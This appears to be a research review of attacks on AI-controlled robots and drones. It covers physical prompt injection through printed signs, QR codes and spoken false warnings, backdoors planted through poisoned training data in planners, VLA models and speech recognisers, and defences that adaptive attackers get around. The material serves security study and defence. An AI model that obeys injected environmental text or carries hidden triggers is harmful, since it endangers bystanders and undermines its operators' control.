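In the landing task, a drone making an emergency landing must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attacker uses a sign to label the crowded roof as safe. In the tracking task, police send a drone to find one of their patrol cars, and the attacker labels a civilian car with the name of the police department. The tracking system, CloudTrack, uses a detector to find all the cars and a vision-language model to identify the one that matches the description.

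The best success rates in simulation were 72.8% for landing and 81.8% for driving. For tracking, the paper's introduction gives 95.5%, but its results show 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL, and its conclusion gives a maximum of 93%. The signs worked almost as well on new images with GPT-4o, but less well with InternVL:

| Task, new images | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
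|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The columns without a sign show how often the model gave the attacker's answer anyway. InternVL did so in a third of the driving images, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points there. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable on new images because it reads better. Both models date from 2024. If this explanation is right, newer models won't become safer just by reading more accurately.

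The team also printed signs and tested them on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle directly in its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly directed the vehicle to proceed in 4.3% of cases. That rate rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign beside the path. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively.

In its explanation for one of these tests, GPT-4o identified the obstacle, read the sign and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then told the vehicle to move forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. The camera and the model's perception had both worked. A model's stated reasons don't always reflect how it reached its answer, but these fit the result.

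These percentages count the model's answers to photographs from the vehicle's camera, not collisions. In the comparison without an attack, the team removed the sign, so the test doesn't show what a sign with irrelevant text would do. The simulated results provide some evidence on this, because badly worded signs with optimised colours never worked on GPT-4o in the tracking task.

A closed-loop test in a flight simulator gave a similar result. Without a sign, the drone always landed on a clear roof instead of one covered in debris. When the debris-covered roof had a sign on it, the drone went there in 92% of runs. All the runs followed the same flight path, so this figure doesn't show how well the sign would work from other directions.

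Words also seem more efficient than patterns for attacking this kind of robot. The team used full knowledge of a third model, LLaVA, to compute an ordinary adversarial patch for the landing task. The patch succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% when it covered 64%. The comparison is loose because the team hadn't tested the signs on LLaVA.

The model must be able to read a sign, so a passer-by could notice it too. But signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also changed DriveLM's decision in single examples, and many passers-by might not understand them. UC Santa Cruz's announcement of the research, *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), calls such attacks "environmental indirect prompt injection".

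### Attacking without knowing the task

A stranger who wants to mislead a robot in a shopping centre won't usually know what its user has asked it to do. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require this knowledge. The attacker knows only public information, such as the system's name, and can't send the system test questions.

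The attacker looks for a printed text that works on average over the requests a user might make, an approach also used in the attack by Chen and colleagues on audio-language models. The attacker tests candidate texts in advance, keeps those that models read and follow most reliably, and prints one on an ordinary object such as a poster or a paper bag. The attacker then chooses a place for the object where the model is likely to notice it but people are unlikely to find it odd.

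The attack succeeded 70 to 98% of the time across ten models in simulated homes and cities. On a ground vehicle with a camera, it succeeded in more than 80% of attempts, despite changes in distance and lighting, rotated text and motion blur. The tasks included planning, navigation and answering questions about a scene, so a successful attack could be a wrong answer rather than a wrong movement.

Ling and colleagues also gave four models a name and found that the models were more likely to follow text addressed to their own name than to other names. The experiment was small and preliminary, but the result matters because a commercial robot's name is usually public.

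### Two robot dogs on stage

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated prompt injection on a commercial robot. Antipov (2026) describes the talk, "Kinetic Prompt Injection", in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*. The robot was a Unitree Go2, which is four-legged and about the size of a dog, running Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 models. The team used only the robot's standard camera and microphone, and didn't break into its controller or change its firmware.

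In one demonstration, people spoke near the robot, the model treated their words as part of its context, and the robot behaved more aggressively. The team compared its behaviour before, during and after the speech. In another demonstration, a QR code contained instructions for the robot to find a person by a detail of their clothing, run up to them and jump. A QR code hides the instructions from passers-by, who could read them on a written sign.

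BT6 described three kinds of failure. The robot may move in a way that conflicts with its task or safety rules, it may start taking orders from the attacker's material instead of from its operator, or it may ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's later orders. The last kind is especially worrying because a person who sees a robot misbehave will probably tell it to stop.

The effect of an injected instruction depends on which actions the model can take. BT6 reported that the Go2's software includes a skill whose name refers to attacking people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. The name alone doesn't show what the skill does, but using the command would remove a protection that doesn't depend on the language model's judgement. BT6 also found ordinary firmware flaws in the robot, which an attacker could use without deceiving any model.

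iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a simpler demonstration that the security company VicOne gave at a conference in Taiwan earlier in 2026. VicOne had trained a robot dog's VLA model so that the dog took up a fighting stance when shown a picture of a boxer and made a heart shape with its front legs when shown a picture of a smiling woman. A researcher then placed a conference flyer with large, bold words about combat over the woman's picture, and the robot punched instead of making a heart.

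VicOne says the model read the words as an instruction. That may be right, but the flyer also covered part of the picture that normally produced the heart. If the model had learned mainly two responses, hiding the cue for one could have produced the other. A blank flyer in the same place, or one with large, bold words about gardening, would have tested this, but iThome mentions neither. VicOne also trained the model itself and sells security for robots, so the demonstration is weak evidence about any product that other people use.

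The Black Hat talk shows that an attack can work from start to finish on a robot that anyone can buy, with models from 2026. This is useful because most of the experiments above stop at the model's answer. But a staged demonstration can't show how often an attack works. An attack that rarely works can still succeed on its first public attempt, and presenters normally rehearse and choose favorable conditions. Antipov reports no success rates for BT6's attacks, and iThome gives no number of trials for VicOne's.

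### False warnings that make a robot stop

An attacker who only wants a robot to stop working doesn't need a harmful instruction. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested short safety warnings that any bystander might shout. A robot should obey such a warning if it is real, so the attack exploits a response that the robot's designers want.

The researchers simulated a household robot that received a picture of a room, a task, and a transcript of nearby speech. At each step the model chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, stopping or alerting a person. The attacker could add only a short phrase to the transcript. The 15 phrases included direct orders to stop, in English and Chinese, and reports of hazards such as smoke or an overheating motor. The researchers inserted the phrases as text and didn't test a loudspeaker, microphone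 or real robot.

With no special defence, the five most effective false warnings stopped the robot in 67.6% of trials on average. The rate was 84% for Qwen3-VL, 71% for Gemini 3 Flash, 70% for GPT-5 Nano and 45% for InternVL3.5. Without a false warning, the models stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials. Averaged over all the models and defences, the success rate ranged from 1.7% for the worst phrase to 33.9% for the best.

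Direct orders worked better than descriptions of danger. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models can check many hazards, such as a spill on the floor, against the picture, while a camera can't show that a motor is overheating. This fits the results for those two hazards, since the motor warning stopped the robot in 10.9% of trials and the spill warning in 2.4%. It doesn't explain why a warning about a gas leak, which is also invisible, stopped the robot in only 3.8%. That may be because the models responded to the gas warning in another way. In one set of trials, it stopped the robot only 5% of the time but disrupted its work 59% of the time, mostly through actions such as alerting someone.

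Different warnings in combination were much more effective than one warning repeated:

| Warnings | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| The same one three times | 80.0% | 59.4% | 29.2% | 43.3% |
| Three different ones | 98.3% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 90.0% |

The models seem to treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency, which would be sensible if the warnings came from different people or sensors, but here one attacker supplied them all. Or three phrases may simply give the attacker three chances to include one that the model is sensitive to. To test this, the researchers compared pairs of stop orders, which worked 28.0% of the time, with pairs that combined a stop order and a hazard, which worked 31.3% of the time. That favours the first explanation, but the difference is too small to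 settle the question.

The tendency to stop doesn't seem to come from safety training. Qwen3-VL stopped in 13.8% of trials normally and in 14.5% after its safety training was largely removed. A general tendency to follow instructions may be enough to cause it, though the researchers tested this on only one model.

### Ignoring false warnings and missing real ones

Steinberg and Gal tried to prevent the attack by adding instructions to the model's standing prompt. The table gives the averages across the four models for the five strongest phrases. The last column also counts false alarms and responses in which the robot only acknowledged the warning.

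| Added instruction | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Obey only a registered voice | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Be cautious and alert the operator, but don't stop | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Ignore all audio | 11.7% | 40.9% |
| Wait for three warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

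The registered-voice rule helped least because the model received only a transcript and couldn't recognise a voice from it. Marking the operator as verified and the attacker as unknown in the transcript didn't solve the problem either. It reduced how often InternVL3.5 stopped from 11.8% of trials to 4.9%, averaged over all phrases and defences, but Gemini and Qwen3-VL stopped slightly more often. A model can therefore receive speaker labels without using them to choose which commands to follow.

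The most effective rule has a weakness because an attacker can play three warnings as easily as one, and a frightened person may shout only once.

The column for all disruption probably overstates the remaining harm. Much of the disruption comes from Qwen3-VL, which was disrupted in 98% of trials when told to ignore audio. It usually replied that it had heard the warning and would continue its task, which used up a turn but might delay a real robot only briefly. It often did this without an attack too, and the researchers attribute only 31.5 of the 98 percentage points to the false warning. The instruction to alert the operator also scores badly, partly because the study counts an alert as a disruption even when the robot was following that instruction.

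The more serious problem is what happens to real warnings. Suppose a false warning and a real one have the same transcript, and the camera shows nothing unusual in either case. The model then receives identical inputs, so it must stop equally often for both:

share of real warnings missed = 1 − share of false warnings obeyed

Cutting false stops from 68% to 12% would therefore increase missed real warnings from 32% to 88%. The researchers found this trade-off when they told the models to ignore audio. All four then responded to fewer than 7% of real hazards, and GPT-5 Nano to only 0.6%. The instruction may not have caused all of these misses, because the models often failed to stop for spoken hazards under the other instructions too.

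When the inputs are identical, better wording can't remove the trade-off, so the robot needs more information, such as the motor's temperature or a check of the speaker's voice before transcription. Steinberg and Gal recommend voice checks, separate safety classifiers and hardware that can stop the robot without relying on the language model, but they didn't test any of these.

They also acknowledge that someone close enough to play a warning could simply block the robot's path or unplug it. The attack would be more useful to someone who could alter many robots' transcripts at once, for instance by breaking into a shared speech-recognition service.

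### Robots have to read real signs

Burbano and colleagues object to the simplest defence against malicious signs, which is to remove all text from the camera image before the model receives it. They argue that this would defeat much of the purpose of using a vision-language model, which is to handle situations nobody programmed in advance. A road worker may hold up a handwritten sign telling traffic to turn around, and a delivery robot may need to read that a lift is out of order. The researchers point to videos of self-driving cars that already struggle to understand people directing traffic at roadworks.

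Accepting orders only from known people has a similar limit. It could work in a home, where the robot can learn who lives there, but in a street or a disaster zone the most important instruction may come from a stranger. Checking who gave an order also doesn't help with signs that contain no orders. Even a robot that refused every written order could be misled by the landing sign, which described a roof as safe, or the tracking sign, which labelled a car as a police car.

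Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot must assess whether an instruction makes sense given the robot's surroundings and task. They suggest filters and further training for this, but did not test either. It may be difficult, because in the vehicle test GPT-4o identified the risk of a collision and still followed the sign.

A partial solution would be to let words make a robot more cautious but never less. A vehicle would obey a sign telling it to stop but ignore one telling it to drive towards an obstacle that its sensors had detected. This rule would have blocked the attack on the small vehicle, and conventional software could enforce it. It wouldn't have prevented the drone from following the wrong car, and anyone could still disrupt a robot by shouting a false warning.

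## Hidden triggers put in during training

The patches and signs in the previous two sections work on models that nobody tampered with during training. An attacker who can interfere with training can give a model a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen trigger. The trigger may be an odd word, a mug on the table or a siren in the background. The robot or voice assistant behaves normally until the trigger appears.

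### How training creates a backdoor

A data supplier can slip altered examples into a dataset that others train on. Someone who publishes a model's weights can release a model that already has a backdoor. A fine-tuning service, which trains an existing model further for a customer's tasks, controls both the examples and the training procedure.

In the simplest method, the attacker copies some ordinary examples, adds the trigger to each copy and replaces the correct response with a harmful one. Training on the mixture then amounts to

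minimise average of *ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *λ* · average of *ℓ*(*f*(*x*′), *t*)

Here *x* is an ordinary input and *y* its correct response, while *x*′ is an input with the trigger and *t* is the response the attacker wants. The constant *λ* sets the weight of the altered examples. This training changes the model itself, unlike calculating an adversarial example. The model can satisfy both terms because the trigger appears in every altered example and in no ordinary one, so it reliably indicates which response training rewards.

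The result of the attack is described by how well the model performs without the trigger and how often the attack succeeds with it. An ordinary test measures only the first. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. If the trigger is two text fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs, and trying them all at one per second would take 79 years.

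### A planner with several trigger words

Some robots use a large language model on a shared server to plan their tasks. A robot's builder can adapt that model to kitchen work, for example, without changing it, by training a short series of numbers, called a soft prompt, that goes in front of every request. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) puts a backdoor in the soft prompt. The attacker supplies the training data or runs the training but never changes the server's model, so inspecting that model would not reveal the backdoor.

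The team first used machine learning to find the combinations of word fragments that most readily steer the model towards a harmful plan. They then trained soft prompts on household tasks, adding these made-up words to some of the requests as triggers. They tested seven models: GPT2-Large, GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two DeepSeek-R1 models. With two triggers per model, the attack succeeded 97.3 to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, the models scored 99.4 to 100%.

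The first score gives partial credit, so a plan to find and pick up a knife without cutting anyone counts as two thirds of a success. The second score counts the absence of harmful steps, so it doesn't show whether the plan works. The team checked that separately by running plans for six tasks in a household simulator. In all five models tested, average success was no lower after the attack, but results on single tasks changed a great deal. Llama-2-7B's success at using a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Because the changes went in both directions, they look more like variation between training runs than damage from the backdoor.

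An attacker with several triggers can switch to another if someone discovers one. Using several may also defeat detectors that look for one word strongly tied to one output, but the team didn't test any detectors. With 20 triggers in GPT2-Large, the least effective optimised trigger worked 98.1% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the least effective hand-picked one.

Optimised triggers also made the backdoor much less likely to go off by accident. With ten hand-picked triggers, other words in the same position produced a harmful response up to 71.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the optimised set. A tester who tried a few nonsense words would probably expose the backdoor that used hand-picked triggers.

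In a demonstration, the team asked a real robot arm to serve an apple and included a trigger word in the request. The arm put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and cut a toy hand. The paper doesn't report how many trials were run. An attacker would also have to get the trigger into a request, by speaking it or altering the text. Someone with that access could ask for something harmful directly, but a filter on requests is less likely to catch a made-up word.

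### Checking the plan before the robot moves

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same group, describes a defence in which a second, trusted language model judges the plan. The judge doesn't need to see the request, so the trigger word need never reach it.

PROTEA first cuts the description of the room down to the objects the plan involves. The judge then considers one action at a time, along with the earlier actions and the current state of the objects. If it finds no harm, a language model updates that state and the judge moves on to the next action. This record matters when steps look innocent individually but are harmful together. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, move the cup to a table and, many steps later, serve coffee in it.

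To test the method, the team took 750 household plans and inserted harmful behaviour into some of them, drawing on 91 hand-written behaviours. They compared PROTEA with a judge that read the whole plan and the full room description at once. In the table, "caught" is the share of harmful plans that the judge flagged, and "correct alarms" is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

| Judge | Whole plan: caught | Whole plan: correct alarms | PROTEA: caught | PROTEA: correct alarms |
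|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

PROTEA therefore made these three judges worse. When they saw one action at a time, they treated walking towards a rubbish bin as a threat and throwing away clean towels as an attack. But PROTEA substantially raised the detection rates of three weaker judges, even when the harmful steps were far apart. When reading whole plans without it, Llama 3.3 caught 78.7% of the harmful ones, Mixtral 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%.

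False alarms could make the step-by-step version hard to use. Assuming the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini with PROTEA stopped about 43% of the harmless ones, compared with 7% when it read whole plans. For a robot that does 20 jobs a day, that would mean eight or nine needless interruptions instead of one or two. All six judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better.

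The researchers inserted the harmful plans in this test themselves, rather than using a planner with a backdoor to generate them. A plan to cut someone's hand should be among the easier to catch. The judges had most trouble with plans that lose important items, such as throwing keys in the bin. In the team's demonstration, a robot arm throws away a container of medicine, which illustrates the danger but not the defence.

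### Backdoors in models that output movements

PROTEA needs a written plan, which a vision-language-action (VLA) model doesn't produce. *BadVLA* (NeurIPS 2025) introduced a backdoor designed for these models. The attacker controls the training, which has two stages. The first changes the visual part of the model so that pictures containing the trigger produce very different internal numbers, while other pictures produce nearly the same numbers as before. The second freezes the visual part and trains the rest on ordinary examples only.

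The trigger produces numbers that the rest of the model was not trained on, so the arm starts normally, drifts off course and misses its grasp. This happens without anyone training the robot to make a harmful movement.

In the simulated LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA models with the backdoor succeeded 93.3 to 100% of the time without the trigger and at most 5% of the time with it. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Models without the backdoor still completed at least 93.3% of tasks with the same triggers in view, so the triggers alone didn't cause the failures.

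BadVLA makes a robot fail but doesn't control what it does instead. *AttackVLA* (2025) trained robots to perform a long series of movements that the attacker chose when they saw a particular object and received a particular phrase. The patches described earlier that redirect a robot to another task worked only if it could already do that task, whereas a backdoor can teach it a new one.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, planted a hidden trigger using altered demonstrations that made up 1% of the training data. When the trigger object was present, the robot might pick up a cup instead of the bowl its user had asked for. Across four vision-language-action (VLA) models in the LIBERO benchmark, the robot completed the attacker's task 78.2% of the time on average. Success at ordinary tasks was 3 to 4 percentage points below published figures for clean models,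 although those figures may come from slightly different tests.

The attack took more than altering 1% of the demonstrations. The attacker also used the model's internals to optimise the trigger's appearance, and controlled the training so that ordinary examples wouldn't overwrite the backdoor. With the same share of altered demonstrations, two earlier methods that mixed the altered data into normal training had an average attack success rate of only 7.7 to 17.9% on each model. On one model, they also cut success without the trigger by almost 16 percentage points, which a routine test might reveal.

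### Everyday sounds as triggers

Speech recognisers can have backdoors too. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) imagined a laboratory that downloads recordings of spoken orders to adapt Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, for a robotic vehicle. An attacker has added background sounds to some recordings and an extra phrase to their transcripts. After training, the sound alone makes the recogniser write the phrase, which the vehicle treats as an order. The team found the smallest version of Whisper highly vulnerable. Software that removes everything except speech blocked some triggers, but its effectiveness depended on the sound and the test conditions.

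A trigger can also be inaudible. In *Can You Hear It?*, Koffas and Conti (2021) reached a 100% success rate with ultrasonic triggers after altering less than 1% of the training data. They also changed an Android app's output by playing the trigger through the air.

Speaker verification is harder to attack this way because the owner usually records their voice after the model is trained. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) describes an earlier approach that sorts the training voices into groups and gives each group its own trigger. The attacker hopes that the victim's voice resembles one of the groups, but may need 25 attempts, which a real system probably wouldn't allow. *MASTERKEY* (2023) tested a backdoor on 921 people whose voices weren't in the training data. Its triggers reached a median similarity score of 0.8 with the stored voices, but the attacker had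 altered 15% of the training data and included every training speaker.

### Who can reach the training data

Robot builders now share much of what an attacker would need to alter. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) reports that LeRobot, an open platform for robot learning, had a community collection of 481 datasets with about 22,900 recorded episodes. To test what a contributor could do with data alone, Bühler and Schutera added three altered episodes to 320 normal ones and trained smolVLA, a small VLA model, to move a Lego brick with an inexpensive arm.

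Without the trigger word, the real arm succeeded about half the time, as it did when trained without any altered data. With the word in the request, it moved to a fixed position and failed all 90 trials. When the training data included only one altered episode, the trigger word cut success to 6.7%, but some of that drop came from the strangeness of the word. A model trained only on normal data succeeded in 27.8% of trials when the same word appeared.

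Bühler and Schutera calculate that the same 1% share of the LeRobot collection would be about 230 episodes, roughly the number in five average datasets from the collection. An attacker might need far fewer, because research on language models suggests that the required number of altered examples stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. Nobody has established whether this holds for robots.

These episodes would be easy to spot, since each repeats a single image while the arm's target position never changes. Demonstrations of a complete but wrong task would look much more natural. People who buy a finished robot or download only the weights can't check for either kind without access to the training data.

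### Whether further fine-tuning removes the trigger

Most people who download a robot model train it further on their own tasks, which might erase a backdoor. *BadVLA* tested this by retraining its models on other sets of LIBERO tasks. The reported success rates on the new tasks ranged from 71.2 to 100%, using a score that combines both quantities:

(1 − triggered success ÷ clean model's triggered success) × (ordinary success ÷ clean model's ordinary success)

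"Success" here means completing the task, and the maximum score is 100%. The model that scored 71.2% completed only 70% of ordinary tasks, compared with 98.3% for a clean model. Since 70 ÷ 98.3 is already 71.2%, the first factor must have been 1, meaning that the robot never succeeded with the trigger present and the backdoor had survived completely.

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, by contrast, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) put BadVLA's backdoor into base models and then fine-tuned the models on clean data, which removed most of the backdoor's effect. If BadVLA's own retraining left the visual part frozen, as its second stage does, that could explain the difference.

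Zhou and colleagues then designed a backdoor to survive. They measured which parts of a model change least during fine-tuning and trained the backdoor into those parts alone. The visual encoder and language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces movements. The table uses the same combined score, after fine-tuning on clean data:

| Model and setting | BadVLA | Backdoor designed to survive |
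|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, simulation | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, simulation | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, real arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

The backdoor's score depended on where it was in the model. On OpenVLA, a backdoor spread across the whole model scored 42.2%, and one in the parts that change most scored 10.8%. Resetting a fifth of the model's modules lowered the surviving backdoor's score only to 90.4%.

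The result on a real robot arm is less dramatic than the 79.8% figure suggests. The arm completed 28.3% of its tasks without the trigger and 5.3% when the trigger, such as a blue mug, was present. But a clean model completed only 29.3%, so an owner used to frequent failures might not connect them with the trigger.

In *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) put backdoors into two public audio models that developers adapt for speech recognition, speaker verification and other tasks. An ordinary sound, such as a siren or a barking dog, made the models produce nearly the same internal numbers whatever anyone said. The backdoors survived normal fine-tuning across nine tasks, but extensively retraining the entire model could weaken them. Each developer would have to repeat that retraining for each task, which is the kind of work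 that downloading a ready-made model is meant to avoid.

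## Checks and hardening, and how they hold up against informed attackers

The microphone and navigation defences described earlier each protect one kind of sensor. More general defences clean the input, strengthen the model, compare its outputs, check its commands or limit what the motors can do. Many stop attacks that were designed without knowledge of the defence. But an attacker can buy the same product and study its defences, so the more useful test is an adaptive attack, which is designed to get around the specific defence being tested.

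Adapting can be as simple as adding a term to the attacker's calculation:

minimise *ℓ*_attack + *c* · *ℓ*_alarm

The first term measures how far the device is from doing what the attacker wants, the second measures how close the defence is to raising an alarm, and *c* sets the balance between them. If the defence is a neural network, the attacker can compute gradients through it as well. A detection rate measured on older attacks doesn't account for attackers who optimise against the defence in this way.

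### Cleaning the input

Adversarial noise depends on exact pixel values, which ordinary image compression changes. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) computed noise that made an image-editing assistant follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attack succeeded 94.2% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, but JPEG compression cut this to 3.6%.

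The team also computed noise that compression would change as little as possible, and this noise succeeded 8.0% of the time. This was a mild adaptation, and a stronger attacker would compute an attack that works on average across many alterations of the image, as patch designers do with lighting and viewing angle. Xie and colleagues, who designed the FlyTrap umbrella, consider input cleaning ineffective against attacks computed this way. Compression also leaves printed signs readable.

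### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers compute attacks while they train the model and teach it to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over *w* the average of [ max over ‖*d*‖ ≤ *ε* of *ℓ*(*f*_*w*(*x* + *d*), *y*) ]

Here *w* stands for the model's weights and *y* for the correct output. The inner part finds the change *d*, no larger than *ε*, that does the most damage. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. If finding *d* takes ten gradient steps, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

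A model trained on altered inputs learns to resist the kind of change those inputs contain. Training on faint noise is therefore unlikely to protect it much from a bright patch, and even training on patches may not be enough. The hardened robot-arm encoder described earlier was trained on patches, yet calculated patches still made the arm fail 65.8% of its tasks.

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports a similarly small benefit from adversarial training for software that predicts where other vehicles will go. The training lowered one measure of the attack's effect from 40% to 35% and slightly increased the model's error in scenes without an attack.

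### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the winning label has a share *p*_A of the votes and no other label has more than *p*_B, no change smaller than *R* can alter the result:

*R* = (*s*/2)(*q*(*p*_A) − *q*(*p*_B))

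The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, and *q* is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. *R* limits the length of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. For *s* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the two values of *q* are 1.28 and −1.28, so *R* is about 0.64.

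The guarantee works because two nearly identical images produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so a small change can't shift many votes. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. (In practice the software estimates the vote shares from a finite number of copies, which leaves a small, known chance of error.)

But 0.64 is a very small change when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 150,000 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it changes each value by 0.0017, less than half of one brightness step on the usual 255-step scale. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 exceeds 0.64. The method is also slow, because with 1,000 copies of each image, a camera running at 30 frames a second would need 30,000 classifications a second.

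### Large patches and moving boxes

A patch that covers 5% of such an image and changes every value it covers by 0.5 makes a change of length about 43, nearly 70 times the guaranteed radius. Extending the guarantee that far with the same vote shares would require an *s* of about 34. Noise that strong, 34 times the difference between black and white, would make the image unrecognizable.

Some guarantees are designed for patches. One approach classifies many narrow strips of the image separately and takes a vote. With 224 overlapping strips, each 20 pixels wide, a patch 30 pixels wide can touch at most 49. It could switch 49 votes from the correct label to another, so the result is safe if the correct label leads by more than 98. The approach fails when the patch is large compared with the object. For example, an umbrella over someone's upper body touches most of the strips that show the person.

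A survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues covers guarantees against patches for classifying images, detecting objects and labelling regions. Tracking differs from classification, where a label either changes or stays the same. A tracker outputs a box whose size can change gradually, and each box determines where the tracker searches next. Even a guarantee limiting false shrinkage to 2% per frame might not help, because if the errors compounded, the box would be half its proper height after 35 frames, or just over a second.

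Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training or guarantee made for trackers that follow a single person. One defence for these trackers removes noise by computing gradients while the tracker runs. The researchers judged it too slow for a drone, which may lose its target if processing falls behind.

### Three ways to check for consistency

Other defences do not change the model but look for contradictions in its results. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which checks whether the type of object the detector reports matches the behaviour of the box drawn around it. A neural network guesses the type of object from a series of these boxes, without seeing the picture inside them. If the detector reports a pedestrian but the boxes have the shape and movement of a car, the software raises an alarm.

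This catches attacks that change an object's label but leave its box alone. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard with 147 series of boxes from cars mislabelled as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.781. It did much worse against the trajectory-prediction attack mentioned above, which moved the box slightly and left the label alone. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes attacked this way.

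*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks tracked objects by looking for their parts. A separate network finds a person's head, torso and limbs, or up to 20 points on a vehicle, and the software matches each set of parts to a tracked box. It raises an alarm if a box or a set of parts has no match. Another network predicts how the parts should move next, so an attacker can't simply make them appear in an impossible pose.

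VOGUES detected 99.49% of attacks applied to digital images and 94.06% of those in real scenes. Muller and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks, which always succeeded when they could alter the digital image without limit. However, these attacks had to change pixels by an average of 127 on the 255-step scale, which anyone would notice. When the team used a projector to attack real scenes, VOGUES caught every adaptive attack that deceived the tracker. The projector cost about $200 and was too dim to overcome the surrounding light. The team estimated that a daytime attack would need one costing around $375,000.

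That estimate applies only to projected light. A printed pattern reflects daylight, so daylight doesn't wash it out, and a strong pattern on an umbrella doesn't necessarily look suspicious. When Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States, only 5.9% found the FlyTrap pattern suspicious.

*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) monitors the vehicle's own movement. It predicts the vehicle's next speed from its recent speeds and raises an alarm if the actual speed differs too much from the prediction. The method relies on attacks working in some frames and failing in others, which makes the vehicle move jerkily.

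### FlyTrap against the three checks

Xie and colleagues tested all three checks against their umbrella patterns, then redesigned the patterns to avoid detection. To get past PercepGuard, they required the false box to have the proportions of a person. To get past VOGUES, they also required the pattern to make an object detector and a pose estimator find a person on the umbrella, in the pose the real person held just before opening it.

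| How often the check raised an alarm | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Attack designed without the check in mind | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Attack designed around the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The attacker could evade PercepGuard without making the patterns less effective. On the single-frame measure of success described earlier, the redesigned patterns averaged 57%, compared with 54% for the originals. Evading VOGUES lowered the average to 48%.

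VOGUES still flagged about half of the redesigned attacks, but it flagged ordinary umbrellas more often. Once someone has opened an umbrella, an alarm is therefore slight evidence against a redesigned attack. If the owner accepted an interruption whenever an umbrella appeared, the drone wouldn't need VOGUES. The original VOGUES might have done better than the version tested. Its designers hadn't released the network that checks movement, so Xie and colleagues trained a replacement. They also had to adapt the method from tracking many objects to tracking one.

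VisionGuard never detected the attack, even at settings sensitive enough to produce alarms during normal tracking. A drone following a steadily shrinking box moves much as it would if the person were walking away, so its speed changes smoothly. This result is weaker evidence than the others because it comes from one simulated attack of about 13 seconds, with movement in a straight line.

The tests of PercepGuard and VOGUES used videos with the patterns added by computer. Neither check was tested on a flying drone with a printed umbrella designed to evade it.

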